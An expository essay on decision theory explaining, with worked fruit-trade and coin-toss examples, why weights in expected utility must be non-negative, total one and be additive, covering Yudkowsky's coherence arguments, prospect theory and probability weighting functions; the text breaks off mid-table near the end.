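# Weighting the branches of an uncertain choice, and why the weights must be probabilities

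## Scoring an uncertain choice branch by branch

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its options will lead to. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a company, or a computer program. The standard method is to score each option by listing the ways it could turn out, giving each outcome a number for how good it would be, multiplying each number by a weight, and adding up the products. The agent then chooses the option with the highest total. When the weights are probabilities, the total is called expected utility, and expected utility theory holds that a rational agent ranks its options by expected utility.

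The procedure does not require the weights to be probabilities, although textbooks mostly assume they are. An agent could multiply by other numbers, which raises the question of what would go wrong if it did.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's "Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility" uses the example of someone deciding whether to bring an umbrella on a long walk. A *branch* is one of the mutually exclusive ways an uncertain matter can turn out. Here the two branches are "it rains" and "it does not rain". An *outcome* is what the agent ends up with after choosing a particular option in a particular branch, so the outcome of leaving the umbrella at home when it rains is getting wet. *Utility* is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The walker might give 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry while carrying the umbrella, and 0 to getting wet.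 A *weight* is the number by which the agent multiplies the utility in a branch, say 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain. An option is *dominated* if another available option does at least as well in every branch and better in at least one. For example, an umbrella with a hole in it is dominated by an equally light one without a hole, because the two are equally good on a dry day and the one without a hole is better in the rain.

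### The procedure, worked with fruit

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an informal introduction to the subject, gives a simple example. An agent values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. It has one apple. Someone offers to take the apple and flip a coin, giving the agent one orange on heads or three plums on tails. The agent must decide whether to trade.

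1. List the branches. They must exclude one another and between them cover every possibility. Here they are heads and tails. (An agent that takes seriously the chance of the coin landing on its edge needs a third.)
2. Value the outcome in each branch. Heads brings an orange, worth 2. Tails brings three plums, worth 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.
3. Multiply each value by the weight of its branch. With a weight of 0.5 on each side of the coin, the products are 0.5 × 2 = 1 and 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75.
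4. Add the products. The trade scores 1.75.
5. Compare. Keeping the apple leaves the agent with something worth 1 however the coin lands, so it scores 1, and the agent should trade.

In symbols, if an option leads to utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₙ in the n branches, and the branches carry weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, then

score = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

The branches have to be fine enough that each option has exactly one outcome in each of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), gives the example of a cook deciding whether to crack one more egg into an omelette. The cook needs the branches "the egg is fresh" and "the egg is rotten", because cracking the egg gives a large omelette in the first and a ruined omelette in the second. Leaving the egg out gives a small omelette in both, but the cook still lists that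 option in the table and scores it against each branch.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On expected utility* (2022), pictures an option as a city. Each branch is a plot of land whose area is the branch's probability, and the building on it is as tall as the utility of the outcome there. The option's score is the total volume of the buildings. In his main example, an agent that values every life equally can save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving a thousand. The certain rescue is a very low building that covers the whole city, with a volume of 1. The gamble is a thin tower in an almost empty city, with a volume of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.

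The usual claim is only that a rational agent's choices fit some assignment of weights and utilities, whether or not the agent ever thinks of such numbers. Hardly anybody thinks that people do this arithmetic before every decision, or that they should.

### Why the zero and the unit of utility are arbitrary

Valuing an apple at 1 was a convention. If we value it at 2 instead, an orange is worth 4 and a plum 1, so the trade scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 against 2 for keeping the apple. Every number has doubled, and the trade still wins. The zero point is also a convention. If we add 10 to the original value of each final outcome, the apple is worth 11, the orange 12 and the three plums 11.5. The trade then scores 6 + 5.75 = 11.75 against 11, the same 0.75 lead as on the original scale.

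The general rule takes one line. Replace every utility u by xu + y, where x is any positive number and y any number at all. The score becomes

w₁(xu₁ + y) + … + wₙ(xuₙ + y) = x(w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ) + y(w₁ + … + wₙ).

If the weights total one, the last term is y. Every option's old score is then stretched by the same factor and shifted by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degree sizes, but they always give the same answer about which of two days is warmer. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls this kind of scale an interval scale. On such a scale it makes no sense to ask whether tea is worth twice as much as coffee to somebody, because moving the zero would change the answer.

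What the scale does fix is the spacing. Suppose the walker keeps the same order of preference but with different gaps:

| Outcome | First set of utilities | Second set of utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, hands free | 10 | 8 |
| Dry, carrying the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Wet | 0 | 2 |

On the first set, taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. On the second, taking it scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. Both sets rank the outcomes in the same order, but they favor opposite choices. This is because the middle outcome is halfway between the worst and the best in the first set, but only a third of the way up in the second, since (4 − 2)/(8 − 2) = 1/3. Leaving the umbrella gives a 0.4 chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, so it scores higher exactly when the middle outcome is less than 0.4 of the way up.

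That suggests a way to measure an agent's utilities from its choices. Economists around 1900, such as Vilfredo Pareto, doubted this was possible, since a plain choice of tea over coffee shows which the agent prefers but not by how much. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, and we set milk at 0 and tea at 1. We then look for a lottery between tea and milk that the agent finds exactly as good as coffee for certain. If that lottery gives a 1/5 chance of tea, coffee is worth 1/5. This reverses the scoring procedure by inferring utilities from choices, and it assumes that the agent's weights match the stated chances.

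Money is different from utility. Daniel Bernoulli illustrated this in 1738 with a lottery ticket that gives even chances of 20,000 ducats and nothing. A rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it, but a poor man cannot. The prizes and chances are the same for both men, so the difference must be in how much the prizes are worth to them. Suppose 9,000 ducats are all the poor man has, and he gives utility 0 to having nothing, 8 to having 9,000 ducats and 10 to having 20,000. The ticket scores 0.5 × 10 = 5 for him, and keeping his money scores 8. Each ducat in that range is worth about the same to the rich man, so his utilities are 0, 9 and 20. For him, the ticket scores 10 and keeping the 9,000 ducats scores 9. Bernoulli thought that each further ducat adds less utility than the one before, and the same can hold for other goods. The fruit example was based on the assumption that three plums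 are worth three times as much as one. An agent that soon tires of plums should give three of them a lower value and recalculate the score.

Most decision theorists today read utility as a measure of preference, so it doesn't have to measure pleasure or self-interest. A person may, for example, prefer giving money to charity over spending it on dinners.

### When one option dominates another

The weights made no difference to the choice in the fruit example. An orange is worth more than an apple and so are three plums, so the trade leaves the agent better off whichever way the coin lands. Refusing it is a dominated option, and an agent can see that without any opinion about the coin. If the prize on tails is one plum instead of three, the agent gains on heads and loses on tails, so neither option dominates and the choice depends on the weights. If w is the agent's weight on heads and 1 −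 w its weight on tails, the trade scores 2w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 1.5w, which is more than the apple's value of 1 just when w is more than 1/3.

A series of choices can also be dominated, even when each one looks harmless. Yudkowsky describes a trader, Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She gives 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, three apples fewer than if she had not traded. This is a loss however much she likes oranges, as long as she values apples. She bought oranges at four apples each and sold them at two and three, and no single pair of values for apples and oranges justifies all three trades.

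A charge of dominance has an advantage over the more familiar long-run defence of expected utility because it applies even to a single choice. The agent has passed over an option that is at least as good in every branch and better in some. The long-run defence relies on repetition. An agent that keeps taking Carlsmith's 1% chance of saving a thousand lives will, over very many independent tries, save about ten times as many people as one that keeps taking the certain rescue. But on any one occasion the gamble will probably save nobody, and Carlsmith doubts that appealing to the long run answers this objection. Some choices, such as that of a career, come up only a few times, and the gambles may fail together. If they all depend on the same fact, and that fact is unfavourable, the agent loses every time.

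Dominance becomes contentious when the choice itself is evidence about the branch. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969, a predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $1 million in a closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to also take an open box containing $1,000. Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in either branch. Evidential decision theorists, however, let the weights depend on the choice. If dollars count as utility for simplicity, they score the closed box alone at 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 and both boxes at 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000. Causal decision theorists give "the million is there" the same weight for both options, so taking both boxes scores $1,000 higher whatever that weight is. The two schools agree about fair coins and dice, because accepting a trade is no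 evidence about how they will land.

### A short history

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, showed how to derive an agent's utilities and degrees of belief from its preferences among gambles, in an essay written in 1926 and published in 1931, after his death. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached the subjective view of probability independently at almost the same time. His best-known statement of it, *La prévision* (de Finetti 1937), grew out of lectures he gave in Paris in 1935. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti*, calls its definition of probability analogous to Ramsey's. De Finetti is also a source of the Dutch book theorem, which shows that an agent whose betting prices break the rules of probability is exposed to a set of bets that loses whatever happens. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern,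 working in economics, took the probabilities as given and proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few conditions ranks gambles by expected utility, measured on a scale whose zero and unit can be chosen freely. The decision theorist Fishburn observes that their theory bypasses the question of subjective probability. Leonard Savage returned to that question in 1954 with a theorem that starts from preferences among acts. As restated by Molnar (2017) in *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility*, the theorem derives both the utilities and a unique probability function from seven axioms.

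### What rules must the weights obey?

Someone who has never learned about probability could look at the fruit example and ask where the 0.5 came from, and why the two weights should not be 0.6 and 0.7. Citing the textbook axioms doesn't answer this, since the axioms are what the person is asking about. Yudkowsky instead starts with an agent that already multiplies values by numbers of some kind and adds the results. He asks what rules those numbers must obey, and whether an agent whose numbers break a rule will at some point choose a dominated option.

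The weights must meet three requirements, which writers often conflate. First, the weights on a full set of branches must add up to one. Second, splitting a branch into parts that lead to the same outcome must not change an option's score, so if A and B are mutually exclusive, the weight of "A or B" must equal the weight of A plus the weight of B. Third, a branch must keep the same weight in every choice, regardless of which option the agent is scoring or what prizes depend on the branch. Non-negative weights that meet all three requirements are probabilities.

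## Checking that the weights total one

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky tests the first requirement with two trades. In both trades, the agent values each apple at 1, so its utility is the number of apples it has.

### Two trades with an apple

In the first trade, the agent gives heads a weight of 0.6 and tails a weight of 0.7, and these are the only two ways the coin can land. It has one apple. Someone offers to take the apple and flip the coin, paying 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails. The agent scores the offer at

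0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.48 + 0.56 = 1.04.

The apple in its hand scores 1, so it accepts. It has swapped a whole apple for 0.8 of one, and it could have known this before the flip, because it gets 0.8 apples whichever way the coin lands. Keeping the apple was better in both branches, so the agent chose a dominated option. With 0.8 apples in hand, it will then accept an offer of 0.64 apples on either side of the coin, because it scores that offer at 1.3 × 0.64 = 0.832. After ten trades like this it has about a tenth of an apple.

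In the second trade, the weights total only 0.9 over three branches: heads, tails, and anything else that might happen. Someone credibly offers the agent 1.1 apples in every branch in exchange for its apple. If the weights are 0.45, 0.4 and 0.05, for example, the offer scores 0.495 + 0.44 + 0.055 = 0.99. That is less than the apple's value of 1, so the agent turns down a free tenth of an apple.

The branch for "anything else" makes the list complete. The weights on an incomplete list can total less than one without being wrong. A total above one is wrong even if the list is incomplete, because adding a missing branch can't lower the total unless the new weight is negative. The first trade therefore shows that the weights on mutually exclusive branches should total at most one, and the second shows that the weights on a list covering every possibility should total at least one.

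The offer must also be credible. An agent that thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the other party will never hand over the apples has a further branch, with a weight of 0.1 and no apples in it. This agent also scores the offer at 0.99, but its weights total one and its refusal is sensible. An agent might also refuse 1.1 apples because they will only arrive next year, and a refusal due to impatience is not evidence about its weights.

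### The general case

Let W be the total of the weights on a full set of branches, and take an option that leads to the same outcome x in every branch. Its score is

w₁u(x) + … + wₙu(x) = W·u(x).

If every branch gives the same outcome x, the weighted sum is W·u(x), where W is the total of the weights. Holding x for certain scores u(x). An agent that will have 0.8 apples however the coin lands is certain to have 0.8 apples, so the two scores should be equal. Unless u(x) is zero, they are equal only if W = 1.

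If an agent's weights don't total one, it will misjudge some trades. With a total of W, it swaps one apple for x apples in every branch if Wx is more than 1, or equivalently if x is more than 1/W. With a total of 1.3 it accepts anything above about 0.77 apples, and with a total of 0.9 it refuses anything below about 1.11. A total closer to one narrows the range of offers it misjudges, but it can still make bad trades when the stakes are larger. Even if people only trade whole apples, an agent whose weights total 1.01 will swap 102 apples for 101, because 1.01 × 101 = 102.01.

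In a comment on *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a reader pointed out that fruit could have negative value for an agent. Weights that total more than one still lead to bad choices in that case, because they exaggerate bad outcomes as well as good ones. Suppose each apple is worth −1, perhaps because the agent has to pay to get rid of it. Swapping one apple for 0.8 apples is then a good trade. But the agent whose weights total 1.3 scores the trade at 1.3 × (−0.8) = −1.04, which is worse than the −1 for the apple it has, so it refuses.

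### How to score the apple in hand

There is a hidden premise in all of this. The agent scored the trade branch by branch, but it took the apple in its hand at face value. It could have treated the apple differently. If it refuses the trade, it has an apple on heads and an apple on tails, so it can score keeping the apple the way the cook scored leaving out the egg, against each branch in turn. That gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3. The trade still scores 1.04, and the agent now refuses it. The same change fixes the second trade:

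| | Score of the trade | Apple in hand at face value | Apple in hand spread over the branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights total 1.3, offer of 0.8 apples | 1.04 | 1 (accepts, wrongly) | 1.3 (refuses) |
| Weights total 0.9, offer of 1.1 apples | 0.99 | 1 (refuses, wrongly) | 0.9 (accepts) |

In general, if an agent scores all its options over one fixed set of branches, multiplying every weight by the same positive number k multiplies every score by k and leaves the ranking unchanged. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, a philosophy paper about which features of probability numbers correspond to anything real, scores sure things in this way and proves that the rescaled weights fit exactly the same preferences. It concludes that a total of one is an arbitrary choice of unit. Rescaling preserves the ratios between the weights. For the agent with weights of 0.6 on heads and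 0.7 on tails, an extra unit of utility on tails counts 7/6 as much as one on heads. The same is true for weights of 6 and 7, or of 6/13 and 7/13, which total one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) similarly describes the rules that probabilities are non-negative and total one as "largely matters of convention". It adds that having a maximum at all is not trivial, since lengths and volumes have none.

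People who design scoring rules treat the total the same way. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) puts weights on the features of an outcome, so it is only an analogy, but the algebra is identical. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change how outcomes rank, so the paper uses one list of weights to represent all its positive multiples. It sometimes uses the list that totals one and sometimes the list whose squares total one, whichever suits the algorithm. The second convention would turn 0.6 and 0.7 into about 0.65 and 0.76, which total 1.41, without changing any ranking.

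The total matters once an agent compares scores calculated over different lists of branches. Suppose an agent's weights total 1.3 for a coin toss and 1 for tomorrow's weather. It can have 0.8 apples however the coin lands, or one apple whether or not it rains. It scores the first option at 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04 and the second at 1 × 1 = 1, so it takes the 0.8 apples. The two scores are on different scales, like prices in dollars and euros, so the agent can't compare them directly.

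Scoring an apple at face value is the simplest case of this, because it uses a list with a single branch, "whatever happens", with a weight of one. An agent that scores anything at face value has therefore already chosen its unit, and its weights on every other full set of branches must also total one.

A defender of the odd weights could reply that the agent should describe all its options with one fine-grained list of branches, such as "heads and rain" and "tails and no rain". Savage's theory has this structure. Every option assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and a sure thing is an option that assigns the same outcome to every state. I think the reply succeeds for an ideal agent, for whom the total is only a choice of unit.

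It is a lot to ask of any other agent, though, because every new uncertainty would then enter into the score of every apple. Real agents leave the coin out when they aren't betting on it. An agent that does this needs the same total on every list it uses, and one is the convenient choice, since it lets the agent take sure things at face value. (If splitting a branch never changes a score, the totals on all full sets are automatically equal.)

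### Moving the zero of utility

There is another argument for a total of one, and it doesn't need a dominated option. The zero of utility is a convention, so an agent's choices shouldn't depend on where we put it. Suppose we measure utility as the number of apples minus one. The apple in hand is then worth 0, and 0.8 apples are worth −0.2. The agent with weights of 0.6 and 0.7 scores the first trade at

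0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.7 × (−0.2) = −0.26,

which is less than 0, so it refuses. On the old scale it accepted the same trade. Nothing about the apples, the coin or the agent's tastes has changed.

The algebra shows why. If we add y to every utility, the score of a gamble rises by Wy, while the score of a sure thing taken at face value rises by y. The gamble's lead over the sure thing changes by

Wy − y = (W − 1)y.

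When W is one, this is zero for every y. With any other total, a large enough shift in the right direction will reverse any verdict, including verdicts on gambles in which neither option dominates. Suppose the agent can swap its apple for two apples on heads and nothing on tails. On the original scale, the gamble scores 1.2 against 1 for keeping the apple, and the agent accepts. On the "apples minus one" scale, it scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.1 against 0, and the agent refuses.

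This argument relies on the same premise as the trades. If the agent spreads the apple in hand over the branches, the apple's score also rises by Wy and the shift cancels out, so an agent that scores everything on one list gets no new reason to normalise its weights. Unlike the trades, though, this argument shows that the fault can appear even when the agent hasn't lost anything.

Choosing the zero of the scale carefully protects the agent only when it starts at that zero. Suppose its weights total 1.3 and it values outcomes on the "apples minus one" scale. If it starts with one apple, it gets every sure swap right, because 1.3(x − 1) is positive exactly when x is more than 1. But if it starts with two apples, worth 1 on this scale, and someone offers to swap them for 1.8 apples however the coin lands, the offer scores 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04, so the agent accepts and loses 0.2 apples.

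An agent that reset its zero to its current holdings after each trade would avoid all bad swaps of this kind. But if it were offered a gift of either one apple for certain or 0.8 apples whichever way the coin landed, it would still choose the 0.8 apples, because it would score them at 1.04 and the one apple at 1.

Some theories of choice don't treat the zero as a convention. In the best known, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), people value gains and losses from a reference point, which always has a value of zero. The model uses separate functions to produce the weights for gains and for losses. The weights total one if an option offers only gains or only losses, but they can total more or less than one if it offers both. For example, someone might put 0.4 on the branch where they win a bet and 0.5 on the branch where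 they lose it, for a total of 0.9.

Yudkowsky's trades don't work against this person, because they require weights that have the wrong total even when the outcome is the same in every branch. Such an outcome is either a gain in every branch or a loss in every branch, so this person's weights for it total one and it scores the same as if it were certain. The model also never ranks an option above one that offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome and a better chance of reaching some. So a total other than one does not by itself prove that an agent will choose a dominated option.

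The original version of the theory, from 1979, could rank a worse option above a better one, and it didn't extend easily to options with many outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman note that one could patch it by assuming that people throw out obviously dominated options before scoring any, and by normalising the weights.

Other theories fix the zero without odd weights. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) keeps the stated probabilities but splits utility at a reference point. One can stretch the utilities of gains and losses but can't shift them independently. Under the decision rule in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, multiplying all utilities by a positive number preserves the ranking, but adding a constant can change it. If an agent has preferences like these, switching to "apples minus one" may describe a different agent,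 and the argument from the arbitrary zero doesn't apply.

### Why no weight can be negative

Weights of 1.2 on heads and −0.2 on tails total one, so they pass this check. Suppose an agent with these weights has an apple, which it values at 1, and is offered a coin flip in which it keeps the apple on heads and loses it without compensation on tails. The agent scores the flip at 1.2 × 1 + (−0.2) × 0 = 1.2 and refusing at 1, so it accepts a deal in which it can lose the apple and can't gain anything.

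To see that this always happens, suppose two options differ only in one branch, where the first gives utility u and the second gives a lower utility v. If that branch has weight w, the first option's score minus the second's is w(u − v), because the other terms cancel. When w is negative, this difference is negative, so the agent prefers the second option even though it is worse in that branch and no better in any other. This holds whatever the weights total and wherever the zero of utility is set, and it doesn't involve taking anything at face value, so the case against negative weights is stronger than the case for a total of one.

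Giving a branch a weight of exactly zero produces a tie, so the agent might pick the worse option. This is harmless only if the branch can't happen.

Yudkowsky says that weights must lie between 0 and 1 and can't be numbers like −0.3 or 27, but he doesn't show why. The argument above rules out negative weights. Non-negative weights that add up to one can't include anything larger than one. A weight of 27 on one branch, for example, would require the others to total −26.

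Strictly speaking, the problem is mixing positive and negative weights. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* notes that an agent could make all its weights negative and reverse the sign of every utility, so that better outcomes got lower numbers. The two minus signs would cancel and the ranking would stay the same, so using positive weights is a convention, like the choice of unit. The paper proves that mixing signs, however, always breaks the rule that improving an outcome in one branch never makes an option worse.

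Its example gives two branches weights of 1 and −1. If an apple is worth 1 and no apple is worth 0, having an apple in both branches scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as having one in neither. Having an apple only in the first branch scores 1. The weights total zero, so rescaling cannot make them total one.

*Local Expected Utility in Infinite Dimensions* (2026) uses a mathematical model whose raw weights can be negative and needn't total one. It replaces the negative weights with zero, then divides the remaining ones by their total. On a fixed set of branches, the division changes no ranking, but removing the negative weights does change what the agent chooses. Together, the two steps turn weights of 1.2 on heads and −0.2 on tails into 1 and 0, so an agent that wanted to lose its apple on tails no longer cares what happens on tails.

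### What the argument takes for granted

In a footnote to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky says that none of his examples is really a coherence theorem, meaning a proof that any agent that avoids a certain kind of self-defeating choice must follow a certain rule. He calls them intuitive arguments that such a theorem ought to exist. He also says that the two trades assume that agents use weights, and he looks to other work for a proof that they must. The algebra of W·u(x) is sound, but it makes the same assumption. His second version of the argument, in which a bookmaker buys and sells betting tickets, is easier to extend to many events but assumes even more.

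These caveats can get lost in retelling. *Coherence arguments lead to utility theory*, a blog post that draws on the essay, states as a theorem that an agent with an optimal strategy must behave as if it multiplies utilities by numbers, and that these numbers must total one. Its proof starts with an agent that already multiplies. With weights of 2 and 1, the agent trades a slice of onion pizza for half a slice whichever way a coin lands, because it scores the half slice at 1.5. The post leaves totals below one as an exercise for the reader. At most, this proof supports the claim that the numbers must total one.

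The first half needs its own argument, because an agent can get both of Yudkowsky's trades right without using any weights. For example, an agent could always pick the option whose worst possible outcome is best. It would refuse 0.8 apples on either side of the coin, since 0.8 is less than 1, and accept 1.1 apples in every branch.

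## Checking that splitting a branch does not change the score

Suppose an option gives an apple, worth 1, if a coin lands heads, and nothing if it lands tails. The option scores w(heads) if the agent treats "heads" as one branch, and w(heads and rain) + w(heads and no rain) if the agent splits that branch by whether it rains. The two scores are equal only if the weights are additive.

### Distorting the probabilities one branch at a time

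The best-known weights that fail this check come from a natural idea. Bernoulli replaced amounts of money with utilities before multiplying, and one could do the same to the probabilities. The agent takes the stated probability p of each branch, turns it into a weight φ(p), and scores an option at

φ(p₁)u₁ + φ(p₂)u₂ + … + φ(pₙ)uₙ.

The function φ is a *weighting function*. It never decreases as p rises, and φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = 1. The psychologists Malcolm Preston and Philip Baratta worked with the idea in 1948, and Ward Edwards developed it in the 1950s. The economist Jagdish Handa proposed a version in 1977 that distorts only the probabilities, not the amounts of money. Kahneman and Tversky made a weighting function central to the original prospect theory in 1979. Edwards suggested the name "decision weights" because the transformed numbers need not add up as probabilities do.

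Part of the appeal is conceptual. Expected utility explains a dislike of risk through Bernoulli's idea that each further dollar adds less utility. Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, remarks that most people are briefly disappointed when they first hear this. The idea seems to be about how people value money, while one would expect their attitude to risk to show in how they treat the probabilities.

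The other part is evidence. *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, a survey by Starmer (2000), describes a pair of choices that goes back to the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. No assignment of utilities fits both preferences if the weights are the stated probabilities. The second choice is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so both scores shrink by the same factor and the ranking should stay the same.

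A weighting function can fit them even if utility is simply the number of dollars. Take φ(p) = p/(2 − p), which gives every probability between 0 and 1 a weight below its face value:

| Option | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | 1 | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 0.8/1.2 = 0.667 | 2,667 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | 0.25/1.75 = 0.143 | 429 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | 0.2/1.8 = 0.111 | 444 |

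The agent now takes the certain $3,000 in the first choice and the long shot in the second, as many people do. Functions with other shapes fit other habits. One that gives small probabilities too much weight could explain why people back long shots at the racetrack and why they demand a large discount on an insurance policy with a small chance of not paying out.

### A coin toss between $100 and $90

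The same function fails on a much easier choice. Suppose a coin toss pays $100 on heads and $90 on tails, and dollars still count as utility. With φ(p) = p/(2 − p), each side of the coin has a weight of 0.5/1.5 = 1/3, so the toss scores 100/3 + 90/3 = 63.3. A certain $90 has a weight of 1 and scores 90. The agent would therefore take a certain $90, or even a certain $64, over a toss that never pays less than $90 and might pay $100.

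A function that exaggerates probabilities has the opposite problem. With φ(p) = √p, each side has a weight of about 0.707 and the toss scores 134.4. The agent therefore prefers the toss to a certain $100, even though the toss pays at most $100.

The weights on the two sides total 2/3 in the first case and 1.41 in the second, so this may look like the fault from the apple trades again. In this example, dividing the weights by their total does solve the problem, because each side of the coin then gets one half. It doesn't work in general. Keep φ(p) = √p, divide by the total every time, and compare two gambles:

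- A 50% chance of $100, otherwise nothing. The two weights are equal, so each becomes 0.5 and the gamble scores 50.
- A 25% chance of $100, a 25% chance of $99, otherwise nothing. The weights before division are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.707. They total 1.707, so the gamble scores (50 + 49.5)/1.707 = 58.3.

The second gamble is the same as the first, except that half of the winning branch pays a dollar less, yet it scores 8 points higher. Its weights total one. The split raised the score, because two 25% branches together get more weight than one 50% branch.

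### Wakker's columns

A picture in Wakker's paper shows where the trouble comes from. It is a flat version of Carlsmith's city, with one column for each outcome, arranged from tallest to shortest. The total area is the average payoff. Applying φ to each probability widens or narrows the columns without changing their heights.

As we slowly lower the tallest column, the area shrinks gradually until that column reaches exactly the height of the second. The gamble then has one outcome with probability p₁ + p₂ instead of two with probabilities p₁ and p₂, so the two columns merge into one of breadth φ(p₁ + p₂). If that breadth is more than φ(p₁) + φ(p₂), the area suddenly grows.

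With the coin toss and φ(p) = p/(2 − p), prizes of $100 and $90 give a score of 63.3. Lowering the better prize to $95 reduces the score to 61.7, and lowering it to $90.01 reduces it to 60.0. Lowering it by one more cent makes both prizes $90, and the score jumps to 90, even though the gamble has got worse at every step. With φ(p) = √p, the score drops instead when the prizes become equal. As the lower prize rises from $90 towards $100, the score rises to just over 141, then falls to 100 when both prizes are $100.

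Wakker mentions in a footnote that some people are dissatisfied that so much depends on what looks like a detail of notation. If the agent refused to merge the columns, a certain $90 described as "$90 on heads and $90 on tails" would score 60, and the agent would correctly prefer the toss. But the score of every sure thing would then depend on how finely someone described it. With φ(p) = √p, a certain dollar described as "one dollar whichever of these 10,000 tickets comes up" has 10,000 branches with a weight of 0.01 each. It scores 100, so the agent prefers it to a plain $99.

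### Why φ has to leave probabilities as they are

The failure doesn't depend on these two functions. Suppose that for some p and q, φ(p + q) is larger than φ(p) + φ(q). Compare a chance p + q of a prize with positive utility u against the same chance split in two, with the prize worth slightly more, u + e, in the part with probability q. Everything else about the options is the same. The second option's score minus the first's is

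[φ(p) + φ(q) − φ(p + q)]u + φ(q)e.

The first term is negative and its size is fixed. The second shrinks towards zero as the improvement e gets smaller, so for a small enough improvement the agent prefers the option without it. If φ(p + q) is instead smaller than φ(p) + φ(q), make the prize slightly worse in one part, and the agent prefers the option with the worse prize. An agent that weights branch by branch and never chooses a dominated option must therefore have φ(p + q) = φ(p) + φ(q) for all p and q that total at most one. (This assumes that prizes can improve by amounts as small as we like.)

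Only one weighting function does this, and the proof takes four steps.

1. Setting p and q to zero gives φ(0) = φ(0) + φ(0), so φ(0) = 0.
2. Divide certainty into n equally likely branches. Their weights are equal and add up to φ(1) = 1, so φ(1/n) = 1/n.
3. Join m of those branches. Their weights add up too, so φ(m/n) = m/n. This settles every fraction.
4. Any other probability lies between fractions as close to it as we like. Since φ never decreases, φ(p) lies between the same fractions. For example, 1/√2 lies between 0.707 and 0.708, so its weight does too, and finer fractions close the gap. Hence φ(p) = p.

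The two conditions on φ are mild. If φ(1) were some other positive number c, the same steps would give φ(p) = cp, which only changes the unit. An additive φ without negative values cannot decrease, because φ(p + q) = φ(p) + φ(q) and φ(q) is at least zero. Some additive functions are not straight lines, but Wakker notes that their graphs are so irregular that nobody will ever meet one in practice.

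The proof applies to branches with a stated probability, such as the sides of a fair coin. It doesn't determine what weight an agent should put on rain tomorrow. For rain, additivity only requires the weights of "rain before noon" and "rain, but only after noon" to add up to the weight of "rain".

Fishburn (1978) raised this kind of objection to Handa's theory in *On Handa's "New Theory of Cardinal Utility"*. Starmer credits him with first noticing that such theories can rank a dominated option above the one that dominates it, though Wakker wrote in 1989 that he did not know who had noticed it first. Handa's theory already takes money at face value, so if φ(p) must be p, the agent maximises its average winnings, which is the rule Bernoulli set out to replace. Many economists came to regard the objection as fatal, including Mark Machina, who wrote in 1983 that any theory of this type was unacceptable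 even as a description of behavior.

Mononen proves a similar result in *Expected Utility Without Linearity* without assuming any formula. The agent ranks gambles consistently and prefers more money to less. When two gambles have the same list of probabilities and share a prize with the same chance, the agent ignores that prize. If the agent also respects dominance, and its strict preferences survive small enough shifts in all the prizes, it must maximise expected utility. So an agent that judges each prize separately from the others has to use the probabilities themselves as weights or sometimes rank a worse gamble higher. An agent can avoid both by letting a branch's weight depend on how its prize ranks among the others, as rank-dependent weights do.

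### How prospect theory tried to edit the problem away

Kahneman and Tversky knew about the problem in 1979. Their theory has two stages, and the weighting function applies only in the second. In the first, people *edit* the options. They code outcomes as gains or losses, round awkward numbers, merge branches that have the same outcome, cancel parts the options share, and throw out any option they notice is dominated.

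The second stage has its own safeguard. If every outcome is a gain, the 1979 theory treats the smallest gain as guaranteed and weights only the extra. With φ(p) = p/(2 − p), the coin toss then scores 90 + 10/3 = 93.3, which is correctly higher than 90. This safeguard does not apply when there is a chance of winning nothing. A 40% chance of $100 plus a 40% chance of $90 scores 0.25 × 190 = 47.5, while an 80% chance of $90 scores 0.667 × 90 = 60. The first gamble is better but scores lower, so the agent avoids the worse one only by noticing this in the editing stage.

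Noticing brings a problem of its own, because the agent's choices can go round in a circle. Take φ(p) = √p and three tickets, each of which otherwise pays nothing:

| Ticket | Prizes | Score |
|---|---|---|
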